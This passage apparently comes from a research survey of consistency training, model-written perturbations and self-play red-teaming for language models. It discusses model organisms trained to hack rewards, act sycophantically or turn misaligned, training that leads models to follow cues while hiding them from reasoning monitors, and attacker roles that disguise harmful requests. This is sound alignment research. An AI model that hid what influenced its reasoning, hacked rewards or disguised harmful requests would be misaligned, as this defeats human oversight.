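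Africa and Mani use "consistency training" in a broader sense than matching clean and perturbed prompts. Only two of their seven methods, BCT and ACT, do that. In the other five, the model writes new responses to ordinary prompts, and the researchers then fine-tune it on those responses:

- Self-confidence samples three responses and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
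- Diverse decoding produces three responses with different procedures for choosing tokens, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- Multi-view consistency keeps the model's standard answer only if it agrees with the answer the model gives after step-by-step reasoning or in a structured data format.
- Self-refinement asks the model to improve its own draft.
- Self-rewarding asks the model to score its response from 0 to 5, and adds the score to the training text.

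The table shows how often the organisms misbehaved at the start, in percent, and the average change after training, in percentage points. The last column counts runs of all seven methods.

| Fault | Starting rate | Five response-writing methods | BCT | ACT | Runs in which the fault became rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1 | −9.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 | 63% |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0 | −1.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 | 72% |
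| Spurious correlation | 40.3 | −0.3 | −13.2 | +9.5 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 77.6 | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 | 25% |

Results varied widely between runs. Diverse decoding cut reward hacking by an average of 27.7 points, with a standard deviation of 28.6. Africa and Mani therefore rely mainly on the share of runs that improved. By that measure, the rise in sycophancy is their clearest result.

The large effects of BCT and ACT need more caution, because models trained with them scored 26 and 28 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. Such a model may have stopped hacking rewards because it lost most of its general ability, and it can hardly correct a user's arithmetic either. It is unclear how much of the damage came from BCT and ACT, because the paper's averages for the other methods conflict. Those runs average about 52 percent when grouped by method, but between 25 and 42 percent when grouped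 by starting model.

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from their own results to the starting models. They say an ordinary model seldom defers to anyone on a clean prompt, whereas a sycophantic model organism's clean responses are often already sycophantic. This is one way the first premise can fail, but their own example fits it poorly. The clean prompt in that example just asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and offers no opinion to agree with, so copying the response should have done no harm.

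The response-writing methods give better evidence that the starting model matters. On Llama 3.1 8B, these methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the model organism built from the base model, but lowered it by 0.2 points in the one built from the instruction-tuned version. The instruction-tuned version's earlier training on human preferences seems to have protected it. Africa and Mani therefore advise developers to address sycophancy before applying consistency training, and to test for safety again afterwards.

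The pattern also changed with model size. In the ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking always increased, by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment always fell. Africa and Mani suggest that a fault survives when the model expresses it consistently, and that larger models may hack rewards more coherently. They found that sycophantic responses followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while reward hacks varied widely. This explanation is plausible, but each large model had only one random seed per fault.

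### What selection can and cannot explain

Several of these methods generate candidates and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani derive a condition under which this makes a fault more common. Let

$$\eta(s)=\Pr(\text{the response is misaligned}\mid\text{its score is }s).$$

If $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, the best-scoring of $k$ independent responses is at least as likely to be misaligned as a single random one, and increasing $k$ never lowers the risk. If $\eta$ never rises with the score, selection has the opposite effect.

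Suppose 30 percent of responses are bad and a bad response always outscores a good one. The top-scoring response of two is then bad whenever at least one of them is, which happens 51 percent of the time. With eight candidates, the top-scoring response is bad 94 percent of the time. If bad responses always score lower, the top-scoring response of two is bad only 9 percent of the time. If the score is unrelated to misbehaviour, the figure stays at 30 percent however many candidates the model writes. A developer can therefore estimate $\eta$ from a sample of scored responses before training.

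Most of Africa and Mani's curves of misbehaviour against score were almost flat, with the rate of misbehaviour varying by less than 10 points from the lowest scores to the highest. Selecting responses by score should therefore have had little effect, yet training changed the models' behaviour considerably. Keeping a single unselected response also worked about as well as choosing among many. In one test, self-rewarding reduced reward hacking by 22 percent with one candidate and not at all with eight. These are evidently relative reductions, since the largest in the same experiments, 39 percent, exceeds the starting rate of 22.8 percent.

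Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is the difference between the responses used for training and those the organism would normally give. When they replaced half of the training responses with ones from another 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the reduction in reward hacking grew from 19.5 to 39 percent. Responses from a more capable 70-billion-parameter model instead shrank the reduction from 24.9 to 2.4 percent.

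As a control, the model was trained on its own most probable response to each prompt, with no scoring or selection. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and emergent misalignment by 0.8, close to the averages for the five response-writing methods. Sycophancy barely changed (−0.7 points). Fine-tuning on self-written text could therefore explain much of the improvement in reward hacking and emergent misalignment, while scoring, selection or refinement seems to have increased sycophancy. The evidence for that increase is thin, because only multi-view consistency differed significantly from the control in a direct comparison, and the control also sampled its text differently from most of the other methods.

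Africa and Mani had an independently trained reward model choose among the candidates, as many developers do when they train chat models, but this did not solve the problem. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average increase was just 1.5 points.

### Hiding a cue instead of resisting it

Even a correct clean answer can be a bad target if it leaves something out. Many models reason in writing before they answer, and people or other models can monitor the text. If a model writes "the user thinks it's B, so I'll go with B", a reader knows to discount the answer. BCT trains the model not to write that sentence, because the stored response was generated from a clean prompt with no opinion in it and so never mentions one. The model can lower its loss either by resisting the opinion or by following it without saying so. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate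 Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls the second behavior obfuscation. OPCT should create similar pressure, since its teacher never sees the cue either.

Imran and colleagues' alternative, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), compares only how often an outcome occurs. The model answers each question many times with the cue and many times without it. A program checks whether each answer matches the cue, and reinforcement learning gives response $i$ to the perturbed prompt the reward

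$$r_i=-(p_x-p_{\text{ref}})(T_i-p_x).$$

Here $T_i$ is 1 if the answer matches the cue and 0 if not, $p_x$ is the share of answers that match when the prompt includes the cue, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the share that match without it. Suppose the model picks the user's option 40 percent of the time when the user suggests it and 5 percent of the time otherwise. A response that picks it gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that picks something else gets −0.35 × −0.4 = +0.14. If the two rates were equal, every reward would be zero. A response that discusses the user's opinion and rejects it gets the same reward as one that never mentions it.

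Imran and colleagues compared RMCT with BCT on Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. They trained with one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong option, and tested with that cue and five others on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test. BCT reduced cue-following more than RMCT did on the training cue. On the other five, the two methods did equally well with Llama. With gpt-oss-20b, only RMCT significantly reduced average cue-following on those five, mainly because BCT made the model more susceptible to the one cue that spanned several conversation turns.

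They then measured how often responses mentioned the cue on questions where adding it had switched the model's answer to the cued option. BCT substantially lowered this rate in both models, for the trained cue and, on average, for the other five. A control trained on clean prompts alone indicated that the consistency objective had caused the decline. RMCT caused no significant decline on any of the other five cues. However, it made gpt-oss-20b mention the trained cue less often, so leaving the wording free did not fully prevent the problem.

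Part of the decline in mentions under BCT could be a result of reduced cue-following. Imran and colleagues took one response with the cue and one without, so some answers switched by chance. As a model follows cues less, chance accounts for a larger share of the remaining switches, and a chance switch involves no influence to disclose. But RMCT reduced cue-following on the new cues just as much in Llama without a significant fall in mentions, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

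A model's failure to mention a hint is also weaker evidence of concealment than it seems, because some explanations are just incomplete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) measured whether models would acknowledge a hint at least once if they answered many times. When the hint came from a professor, one small Gemma model acknowledged it on nearly 90 percent of questions within 16 tries, but two other models did so on fewer than half. Extra tries made little difference when the hint was a pattern of black squares or was hidden in metadata.

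Ordinary reinforcement learning can also make models less likely to mention the cues they follow. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model trained in the usual way on mathematics problems kept following wrong hints but acknowledged them less and less. RMCT also rewards only outcomes, so the same could happen over a longer training run. Imran and colleagues point out that developers can add a separate reward for mentioning a cue, though their own experiments did not use one.

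*Position* (2026) proposes using consistency to make reasoning more honest. If a model's reasoning names a factor as decisive, one can change that factor in the prompt and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. Training would reward agreement between the explanation and the behaviour, so the model would not be rewarded just for leaving a cue out of its reasoning.

RMCT's main drawback is the amount of compute it uses. It produced its gains from 64 questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000, but RMCT sampled 256 responses to each question.

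### Learning to ignore too much

Gupta and colleagues tested how BCT, ACT, the attention method and RMCT change a model's response to cues that happen to be right. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with each method on the same 1,213 questions, then chose test questions that the models got wrong without help. They added a suggestion to each question, either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less, and the two rates fell by similar amounts. The drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

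This may not be a fault. The suggestions came with no supporting evidence, and the models did not answer these questions correctly on their own, so they probably had no way to accept only the true suggestions. Resisting all of them makes sense if users are often wrong or trying to manipulate the model, but if users usually know the subject, it makes the model reject many correct answers.

The danger is greater when the added text contains a real reason. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Stengel-Eskin and co-workers in which training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting useful persuasion. They also cite Tang and Khanna, who trained two larger reasoning models on a target equivalent to BCT's and found that the models agreed less with users who suggested the correct answer. Gautam and colleagues saw a related effect in their persona tests, where training on the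 MLP's activations stopped the model from adopting harmful identities but also lowered its alignment in benign cases. BCT did not cause that drop.

Gupta and colleagues' original BCT training data included 239 correct cues, but the target was still the model's own clean answer. For Gemma, that answer contradicted the correct cue in 144 cases, so the model was trained to reject a true statement in favour of its own mistake. They later tried to make BCT more selective by having the targets depend on whether the cue was right, but this mostly weakened the model's resistance to wrong cues.

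The same models also followed too many cues that came later in the prompt than the training cues, which all came before the question. Among cues matched for initial strength, ACT removed 82 percent of Llama's harmful cue-following when the cue came before the answer options, but only 17 percent when it came after them. When the cue came at the very end of the prompt, ACT and the attention method removed less than a tenth, and BCT made Llama more likely to follow a wrong cue than it had been before training.

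An inspection of the models suggests that some errors remain because training weakened the cue's effect without removing its route to the answer. The cue travels through a few attention heads, the units within an attention block that pass information between tokens. After training, Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to their values on the clean prompt, which corrected 60 to 91 percent of the remaining errors that cues had caused. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12 percent.

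RMCT depended least on position in Llama, but as a side effect, the trained Gemma model answered D on 54 percent of questions without any cue. A model with a strong preference for D will appear to resist suggestions of A, B or C. BCT's frozen targets protect against a model that answers every question alike, but RMCT lacks this protection because its reference rate comes from the model as it trains. Imran and colleagues describe an optional extra reward that keeps the reference rate near its starting value. They left it out of their experiments and relied on a general penalty for drifting from a fixed copy of the model.

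### Copying behaviour that someone has checked

Consistency training is better justified when a developer has checked the clean behaviour first. Inoculation prompting can create such a case. A developer who has to train on data with a harmful trait adds a system prompt that describes the trait. One such prompt describes the model as often encouraging dangerous behaviour in its sports advice but otherwise being helpful, honest and harmless. Gautam and colleagues used this technique to make the models whose bad behaviour returned with a special system prompt, and BCT then removed that behaviour.

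Gautam and Shah explain in *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training* that the method suits this problem because the inoculated models' ordinary responses were good targets. A judge almost never rated the models as misaligned when the special prompt was absent. Filtering out the few misaligned responses before BCT made little difference, as one would expect with so few to remove.

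The repair also worked on system prompts that BCT had not trained on. Gautam and Shah tried 17 of them, including paraphrases of the original and indirect prompts, such as an instruction to talk like an extreme-sports professional and skip the disclaimers. For the models trained on sports advice, every paraphrased or indirect prompt produced misaligned answers at most 3 percent of the time. The hardest case was an instruction to be a "malicious, evil assistant", which still produced misaligned answers 11 to 17 percent of the time. The repaired models were safer on this prompt than the original models, which gave misaligned answers 60 percent of the time before any harmful training.

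A commenter on the post asked whether the training might teach a model to ignore system instructions regardless of their content. The reply conceded that the model might ignore instructions about giving harmful advice. It suggested explaining the refusal in the training data and testing which abilities the method damages.

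## Perturbations written by the model

A correct target helps little if the perturbation paired with it is poor. People designed most of the perturbations in the experiments so far, but a model can do some or all of this work. It contributes nothing when a program swaps letters at random, or when people write a template such as "I think the answer is X" and reuse it. It contributes more when prompted to write paraphrases or distracting details, and most when the perturbation is its own mistake, left in place for it to correct. None of these sources is rewarded when the model fails, unlike the attackers trained in self-play.

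### Validity, difficulty and coverage

A useful perturbation is valid, meaning it leaves the right answer unchanged. It is also difficult, meaning it sometimes makes the model fail, since a model learns little from noise it already ignores. The perturbations also need coverage, meaning they resemble the noise the model will encounter in use. A developer can check validity and difficulty one perturbation at a time, but coverage depends on the whole collection.

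For example, a developer asks the model, "A recipe for 4 people uses 300 grams of rice. How much rice do 8 people need?" The model correctly answers 600 grams, and the developer stores that answer as the target. The table shows one candidate perturbation from each kind of source.

| Source | Perturbation | Right answer | Likely effect | Where it occurs in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random character edits | "A recpie for 4 poeple uses 300 grams of rice. How much rice do 8 people need?" | 600 | Almost none | Hurried typing |
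| Human template | The user adds, "I think it's 450 grams." | 600 | The model sometimes agrees | Users with a wrong guess |
| Model's paraphrase | "A dish for 4 takes 300 grams of rice. How much more does it take to serve 8?" | 300 | The model answers 300 and misses the target | People do ask this, but it is a different question |
| Model's own mistake | The reply already begins "Each person needs 100 grams, so" | 600 | The model may go on to answer 800 | Any reply that goes wrong early |

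The paraphrased question is only about the extra rice, though the change looks harmless. Training on the paraphrase with the stored target would teach the model to give a wrong answer to a question it can already solve.

Filtering for difficulty increases the share of wrong targets. Suppose 5 of 100 paraphrases change the answer, and the model answers those 5 correctly but fails on 5 of the 95 valid paraphrases. A filter that keeps only the cases where the model misses the stored target will keep these 10, and half of them will have wrong targets. Irpan and colleagues could safely use this kind of filter on jailbreaks because a request for a weapon is still a request for a weapon inside a role-play.

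Simple automatic edits can be invalid too. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested how well a language model graded students' answers after a program had altered them. Swapping words for synonyms reduced its reliability more than typos or scanning errors did. But in the two failures the paper examines, the swap had changed the meaning or made the grammar wrong, so the grader may have been right to mark the answers down.

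### Edits and paraphrases

Training on simple noise can help a little, though gains as small as those in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) could easily be chance. In that paper, when three quarters of the test instructions were perturbed, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with half of its instructions perturbed scored 0.5 percent higher on MMLU than one trained on clean instructions. A version trained with more noise gained 0.6 percent on a set of reasoning tasks with clean instructions.

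*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compared several kinds of training noise on models that score text. The models included rerankers, which reorder search results, and reward models, which rate a chatbot's replies and can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Most of the attacks edited a bad text until it outscored a good one. Another attack inserted an irrelevant sentence into a good text and succeeded if the score rose.

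The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the reward model, with the average number of edits they needed in brackets.

| Training noise | Random character and word edits | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 (98) | 99.3 (49) | 2.33 |
| Character and word edits | 67.0 (256) | 96.0 (71) | 1.79 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 (163) | 97.7 (74) | 0.03 |
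| Paraphrases written by a Gemma model | 92.7 (128) | 98.7 (61) | 2.23 |
| Several kinds combined, without paraphrases | 62.7 (276) | 97.0 (83) | 0.03 |

The success rates are high partly because the attacker could search for up to 512 steps. Paraphrases, the only noise in the table that a prompted model wrote for training, gave the least protection overall, so Tamber and colleagues left them out of the combined method.

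The comparison was somewhat unfair to training on paraphrases, because none of the attacks was a paraphrase, while two closely matched other training noise. The losses also differed. Training on paraphrases pulled the scores of the original and altered text together, whereas training on edits only penalised an increase in the score. The experiment therefore gives a reason to prefer training on edits when the attacks are also edits, but it does not show that model-written noise is weak in general.

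Results from a reranker give stronger evidence that it matters which types of perturbation the training covers. Training on character and word edits left the reranker slightly more vulnerable to inserted sentences, raising their success rate from 21.1 to 23.0 percent. Training on inserted sentences cut that rate to 0.2 percent but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits. Gupta and colleagues found a similar gap in chat models, where training on cues at the start of a prompt gave little protection against cues at the end.

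A model can also remove noise instead of training on it. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tested this on task instructions in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*. Instructions matter more than a single question because a model that misreads the instruction may fail on every item. In the method they call self-denoising, the model restores a damaged instruction before using it, guided by a few examples.

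They created the damage with two programs that searched for the most harmful edits. One changed characters, and the other replaced words, for example turning "Evaluate the sentiment" into "Estimating the emotion". The table gives the average percentage of accuracy lost on three classification tasks for Llama 3 8B and the smaller Flan-T5 Large.

| Defence | Character edits | Word replacements |
|---|---|---|
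| None | 7.7 | 17.4 |
| Self-denoising | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Self-denoising, repeated up to five times | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| Repeated self-denoising after fine-tuning | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Majority vote over several rewritten instructions | 3.7 | 13.0 |
| Matching the activations of clean and damaged instructions | 5.3 | 11.3 |
| Replacing words to make the text more predictable | 11.0 | 18.2 |

Self-denoising recovered about four fifths of the performance lost to character edits but only a quarter of that lost to word replacements. Misspellings are easier for the model to locate than replacements such as "estimating the emotion", which consist of ordinary English words. Fine-tuning on 2,900 pairs of damaged and clean text helped more with word replacements, but some of those pairs came from the same library as the test instructions, which may have inflated the result.

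### The model's own mistakes

Plausible errors cause similar trouble when a model has to correct its own text. The problem is easiest to study in diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks, called masks, and fill in many positions at a time over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The model chooses the tokens within a round independently of each other, so they may conflict. One such model, LLaDA2.1, therefore has an editing step that can replace a token it has already written. Its developers trained the editor by replacing some tokens in a text with random ones and teaching the model to restore the originals.

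Random tokens are usually easy to spot. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) contrasts them with a model's own mistake of writing "Japan" instead of "France". The sentence still reads well, but the error leads the model to predict "Tokyo" with a probability of 0.91.

Yao (2026), in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, replaced nearly all of the random tokens with the model's own errors. Each training step has two passes:

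1. A program masks 30 to 80 percent of the tokens in a text. The model predicts the missing tokens, and its weights stay unchanged.
2. The program puts some of these predictions into the text and leaves other positions masked. It substitutes a random token for about 5 percent of the inserted predictions.
3. The model reads the result and predicts the original text. Training teaches it to fill the remaining masks, correct its wrong guesses and keep its right ones.

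The loss adds these three tasks with different weights:

$$\mathcal{L}=1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fill}}+0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}}+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}.$$

The model writes the noise, but the target is always the original text, here English educational web pages. The method therefore avoids training on the model's bad answers to clean inputs, which can harm consistency training. It also has good coverage, because the editor is trained on the kind of error that it will later have to correct.

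Yao trained a small set of added weights on 50,000 documents and compared the result with the released model, using the same decoding procedure for both.

| Test | Accuracy before, percent | Accuracy after, percent | Edits per 100 tokens before | Edits per 100 tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 43.7 | 44.6 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 82.4 | 84.0 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
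| CMATH (Chinese primary-school mathematics) | 82.3 | 87.8 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The largest gain came from problems where the old model had found the right answer and then miscopied it. For example, when asked how far a bus travels in 24 hours at 60 kilometres an hour, the old model calculated 1,440 but gave 4,440 as its final answer. The new model answered 1,440. Accuracy did not change on the hard competition problems, where miscopying was rarely the cause of errors.

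These results do not show that self-generated errors are better than random ones. The new model had received more training than the old one, and Yao did not train a third model on random tokens with the same data and compute. The new model's answers to the Chinese problems were also about 55 percent longer, so some of the gain may have come from more reasoning.

In *Revise, Don't Freeze*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for extra training. They used LLaDA-8B, an older diffusion model that normally keeps every token it has written. Their new decoding procedure predicts every position again at each step, keeps only the most confident predictions and masks the rest. At first this made the model worse, because it assigned high confidence to its own mistakes. In a test on tokens that it had confidently got wrong, it kept the wrong token 70.1 percent of the time and restored the right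 one 9.2 percent. After 500 training steps on its own confident errors, the figures were 17.0 and 50.2 percent.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model scored 55.3 percent with standard decoding and 48.0 percent with the new procedure. Training the model on its own errors raised its score with the new procedure to 68.3 percent. The same amount of ordinary training, in which the model only filled in masks, lowered that score to 46.2 percent, so extra training alone cannot explain the gain. But the model given ordinary training never practised correcting visible errors, so training on random errors might also have helped.

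The benefit also depended on one method of generating text. With standard decoding, the trained model scored slightly lower than the original on GSM8K and solved 6.7 percent of the problems in a programming test, down from 14.0 percent. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once, on one model.

### Wrong starts from a weaker model

Models that write from left to right tend to build on their early mistakes. In *DenoiseRL*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained such models to recover from another model's mistakes by starting their replies with part of a failed solution. They perturbed the reasoning rather than the problem statement because changing the statement usually changes the answer.

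A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters first attempted 7,500 mathematics problems eight times each, and the researchers stored its wrong solutions. During training, a stronger model receives a problem and the beginning of one of these solutions, then writes the rest. A program compares the final answer with the answer key, and reinforcement learning rewards correct answers. The training updates exclude the beginning taken from the wrong solution, so the stronger model does not learn to write the mistake.

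Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a wrong start $z$ to a problem $q$ as the accuracy it costs:

$$\text{Intensity}(z;q)=\Pr(\text{correct}\mid q)-\Pr(\text{correct}\mid q,z).$$

A controller adjusts how much of the failed solution the model sees. If $\rho$ is the share shown and $a$ is the share of 16 attempts that reach the right answer, the update is

$$\rho\leftarrow\rho+0.2\,(a-0.75),$$

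with $\rho$ kept between 0 and 0.5. If all 16 attempts succeed, the model sees another 5 percent of the failed solution next time. If only eight succeed, it sees 5 percent less. A fixed rule thus sets the difficulty, and no question writer earns a reward for making problems hard.

The main comparison was with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that scores several attempts at each problem against one another. Averaged over five reasoning tests, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 39.6 percent after GRPO alone and 42.2 percent when GRPO started from failed solutions. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 43.0 and 44.9 percent. When GRPO started from the small model's correct solutions instead, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 36.6 percent, lower than with GRPO alone, so help with the opening steps does not explain the gain. On simulated household tasks, the method raised the success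 rate in new environments from 79.9 to 88.1 percent.

Xu and colleagues then varied the source of the noise. Training with the weaker model's errors gave an average score of 42.2 percent, well above the 40.7 percent from the model's own errors and the 40.5 percent from random tokens. The model's own errors did the most harm at first but became easy to overcome. Late in training, they lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, compared with 3.9 for the weaker model's errors and 0.6 for random tokens.

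This is only weak evidence against training a model on its own mistakes. The "own" errors came from a frozen copy made before reinforcement learning, so the model was trained on mistakes it no longer made. The study did not test errors from the current version, which Yao and Yu and colleagues used. On one of the five tests, a set of especially hard reasoning tasks, training on the model's own old errors also gave a better result than training on the weaker model's errors, 12.2 percent against 10.7.

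Much of the improvement came from controlling difficulty. When the model was always given 20 percent of the failed solution, it averaged about 40.1 percent, only half a point above ordinary GRPO. The full method made responses almost twice as long and training steps 37 percent slower.

All of the final tests used ordinary problems with no wrong start. They show that practice in recovering from errors can improve reasoning, but they do not measure resistance to misleading prompts. The method also depends on an answer key.

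### Noise that occurs in use

Few experiments have compared model-written noise with naturally occurring noise as training data. In the closest one, *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) took natural noise from Wikipedia's edit history. They replaced passages in reading tests with later versions of the same paragraphs if the answer still appeared in the text. They created synthetic noise using 13 ways of altering characters or words, so their results provide little evidence about paraphrases or distractors written by a prompted model.

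Even the natural noise was not always valid. People could still find the right answer in 86 percent of 210 cases in which an edit had made a model fail, so a developer who treated every failure as a robustness problem would be wrong about one time in seven.

Wu and colleagues retrained six small models that select an answer from a passage. After training on Wikipedia edits, all six models did better on the edited passages in one test set, but only four did in the other. Training on synthetic noise also improved performance on natural edits, sometimes more than training on natural edits did. This suggests that noise doesn't have to look natural to be useful, at least for this older type of model.

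Some of the apparent gain in robustness came from lower scores on clean text. On one test set, the weakest model's score on edited passages rose from 47.6 to 51.9, while its score on the originals fell from 70.5 to 63.4. The gap between the two scores halved, but more than half of that reduction came from the fall on the originals, so reporting only the gap would greatly overstate the improvement.

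Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, based synthetic noise on natural noise. They studied logs of people using agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as search engines and booking systems. From these logs they listed common problems, including vague or contradictory requests from users and failed or misleading results from tools. They then had a language model write new examples of these problems. They tuned its instructions so that the examples would make o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, fail as often as possible, while requiring every task to remain solvable.

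Across 24 models, the noise reduced accuracy by an average of 20.8 percent. Tool noise did more harm than user noise, probably because a model can often guess what a vague user meant but not what a failed tool would have returned. Contradiction was the most damaging kind of user noise. It is also the kind whose validity is hardest to guarantee, since a user who gives two conflicting instructions may have changed their mind.

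Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness to noise are not closely related. They report that models with a reasoning mode were less robust than others in most scenarios. These models often treated noise as a clue and built an elaborate argument around it. The detailed scores are more mixed. On τ²-Bench, a test of customer service tasks, eight models were tested with and without reasoning, and six of them lost a smaller share of their score to tool noise with reasoning. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score fell from 0.73 to 0.57 with reasoning and from 0.71 to 0.48 without it. In the search tests, reasoning sometimes made the loss larger.

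Wang and colleagues blame the weakness on training data that developers have cleaned of noise. If they are right, training reasoning models with realistic noise should help, but they tested only existing models and leave this to future work.

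## Training one model as both attacker and defender

Self-play adds an attacker that learns from the model's failures. An early version for language models was SPAG, a word game that Cheng and colleagues published in 2024. One model played both an attacker, who knew a secret word and tried to lead the defender into saying it, and the defender, who tried to work out the word. Fixed rules decided who won, and the game was meant to improve reasoning, not safety. Liu and colleagues class SPAG as an offline method because it learns from games played beforehand. Their own system, Self-RedTeam, applies self-play to harmful requests and updates the model after each batch of games.

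### One round of Self-RedTeam

1. A program draws a seed, which is a short, plain request from the WildJailbreak dataset. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful, and half are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
2. The model receives the seed with the attacker's instructions. It reasons in private and then rewrites the request. A harmful seed should become harder to recognise without losing its intent, and a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
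3. The same model receives the rewritten request with the defender's instructions. It also reasons in private, then replies. Neither role sees the other's reasoning, and the judge sees neither.
4. The judge, a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier called WildGuard, decides whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.
5. These three labels determine the rewards, and reinforcement learning updates the shared weights.

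The attacker rewrites only half of the seeds. The other half go to the defender unchanged, so it also practises on plain requests.

The defender's reward has two parts. It gains $h$ for a harmless reply and loses $h$ for a harmful one. It also gains $r$ for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses $r$ for doing the reverse. The attacker receives the negative of the total. With $h$ and $r$ both set to 1, the payoffs are:

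| Outcome | For harm | For refusal | Defender's total | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request refused | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful request fulfilled | −1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless request answered | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless request refused | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reflections and Fragments* that refusing every request is optimal in any game that scores only safety, provided that a refusal never does harm. The harmless seeds make this strategy suboptimal. When half the requests are harmless, a defender that always refuses averages 1 point a round, while one that distinguishes harmless requests from harmful ones averages 2.

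The payoffs also determine how suspicious the defender should be. Suppose it thinks a request is harmful with probability $p$, and that answering a harmful request means fulfilling it. Refusing is then worth $2p$ on average and answering is worth $2-4p$, so the defender should answer only if $p$ is below one third. For other reward sizes, the threshold is

$$p<\frac{r}{h+2r}.$$

A developer who wants fewer wrongful refusals can therefore raise $r$ relative to $h$, although the threshold never exceeds one half.

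Some outcomes not shown in the table are less sensible. If the defender answers a harmful request with safe general information instead of refusing, it gains 1 point for the harmless reply and loses 1 for not refusing, so the rewards favour a flat refusal. A meaningless reply to a harmless request would probably earn the full 2 points, because it is neither harmful nor a refusal and the rewards don't measure the quality of an answer.

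### How one model learns from opposite rewards

The attacker can earn 2 points from a harmful request but never more than 0 from a harmless one, as long as the defender's replies are harmless or refusals. Training can therefore push the attacker to turn harmless seeds into harmful requests. The defender would then see few harmless requests and could go back to refusing everything. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues give the attacker a faithfulness reward when the judge's label for the rewritten request matches the seed's label, and a penalty when it does not. This check compares only the labels, so an attacker could pass it by replacing one harmful request with a completely different one.

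Since the two game rewards always add to zero, a model trained to maximise their sum would learn nothing from the game. Self-RedTeam instead applies the attacker's reward only to the text the model writes as the attacker, and the defender's reward only to the text it writes as the defender. Because each role has its own instructions, the model can learn a different behaviour for each with the same weights.

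Reinforcement learning also needs a baseline for deciding which attempts did well. An attempt's advantage is, roughly, its reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Self-RedTeam normalises advantages separately for each role $P$:

$$\hat{A}_{P,i}=\frac{A_{P,i}-\operatorname{mean}(A_P)}{\operatorname{std}(A_P)}.$$

Suppose the defender handles two rounds correctly and wrongly refuses a harmless request in the third. Ignoring the drift penalty, its rewards are 2, 2 and 0, while the attacker's are −2, −2 and 0. The average over both roles is zero, so the attacker's only partial success and the defender's only mistake, both in the third round, get an advantage of zero. With separate averages, the attacker gets +1.4 for that round and the defender gets −1.4, so both roles learn from it. Liu and colleagues describe using separate averages as critical, but their published comparisons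 do not include a run without them.

### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues justify the game with a theorem about its Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. They use a simplified score in which an unsafe response gets −1, a safe one gets 0 or more, and a refusal gets exactly 0. By this theorem, the defender's response to every possible prompt at equilibrium scores at least 0 and is therefore safe.

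The proof takes only a few lines. Let $V(A,D)$ be the average score when attacker $A$ plays defender $D$, and let $(A^*,D^*)$ be an equilibrium. Suppose $D^*$ gives an unsafe response to some prompt $u_0$. An attacker that always sent $u_0$ would push the score down to −1. Because $A^*$ already does as well as any attacker can against $D^*$,

$$V(A^*,D^*)\le V(u_0,D^*)=-1.$$

But a defender that refused everything would score 0 against $A^*$. The defender could therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption that $(A^*,D^*)$ is an equilibrium.

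The proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt. Language models normally sample their responses, and in that case the proof establishes only that the average score for each prompt is at least 0. If a good answer scores +1, a defender that gave good answers half the time and unsafe ones the other half would meet that condition, as would one that refused everything. La Malfa and colleagues therefore propose a different goal, which is to rule out defenders that allow harmful outcomes and then choose the remaining one that is most helpful in the worst harmless case.

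"Safe" in the theorem also means safe according to the judge. If WildGuard does not detect some type of harm, a defender at equilibrium can still produce it.

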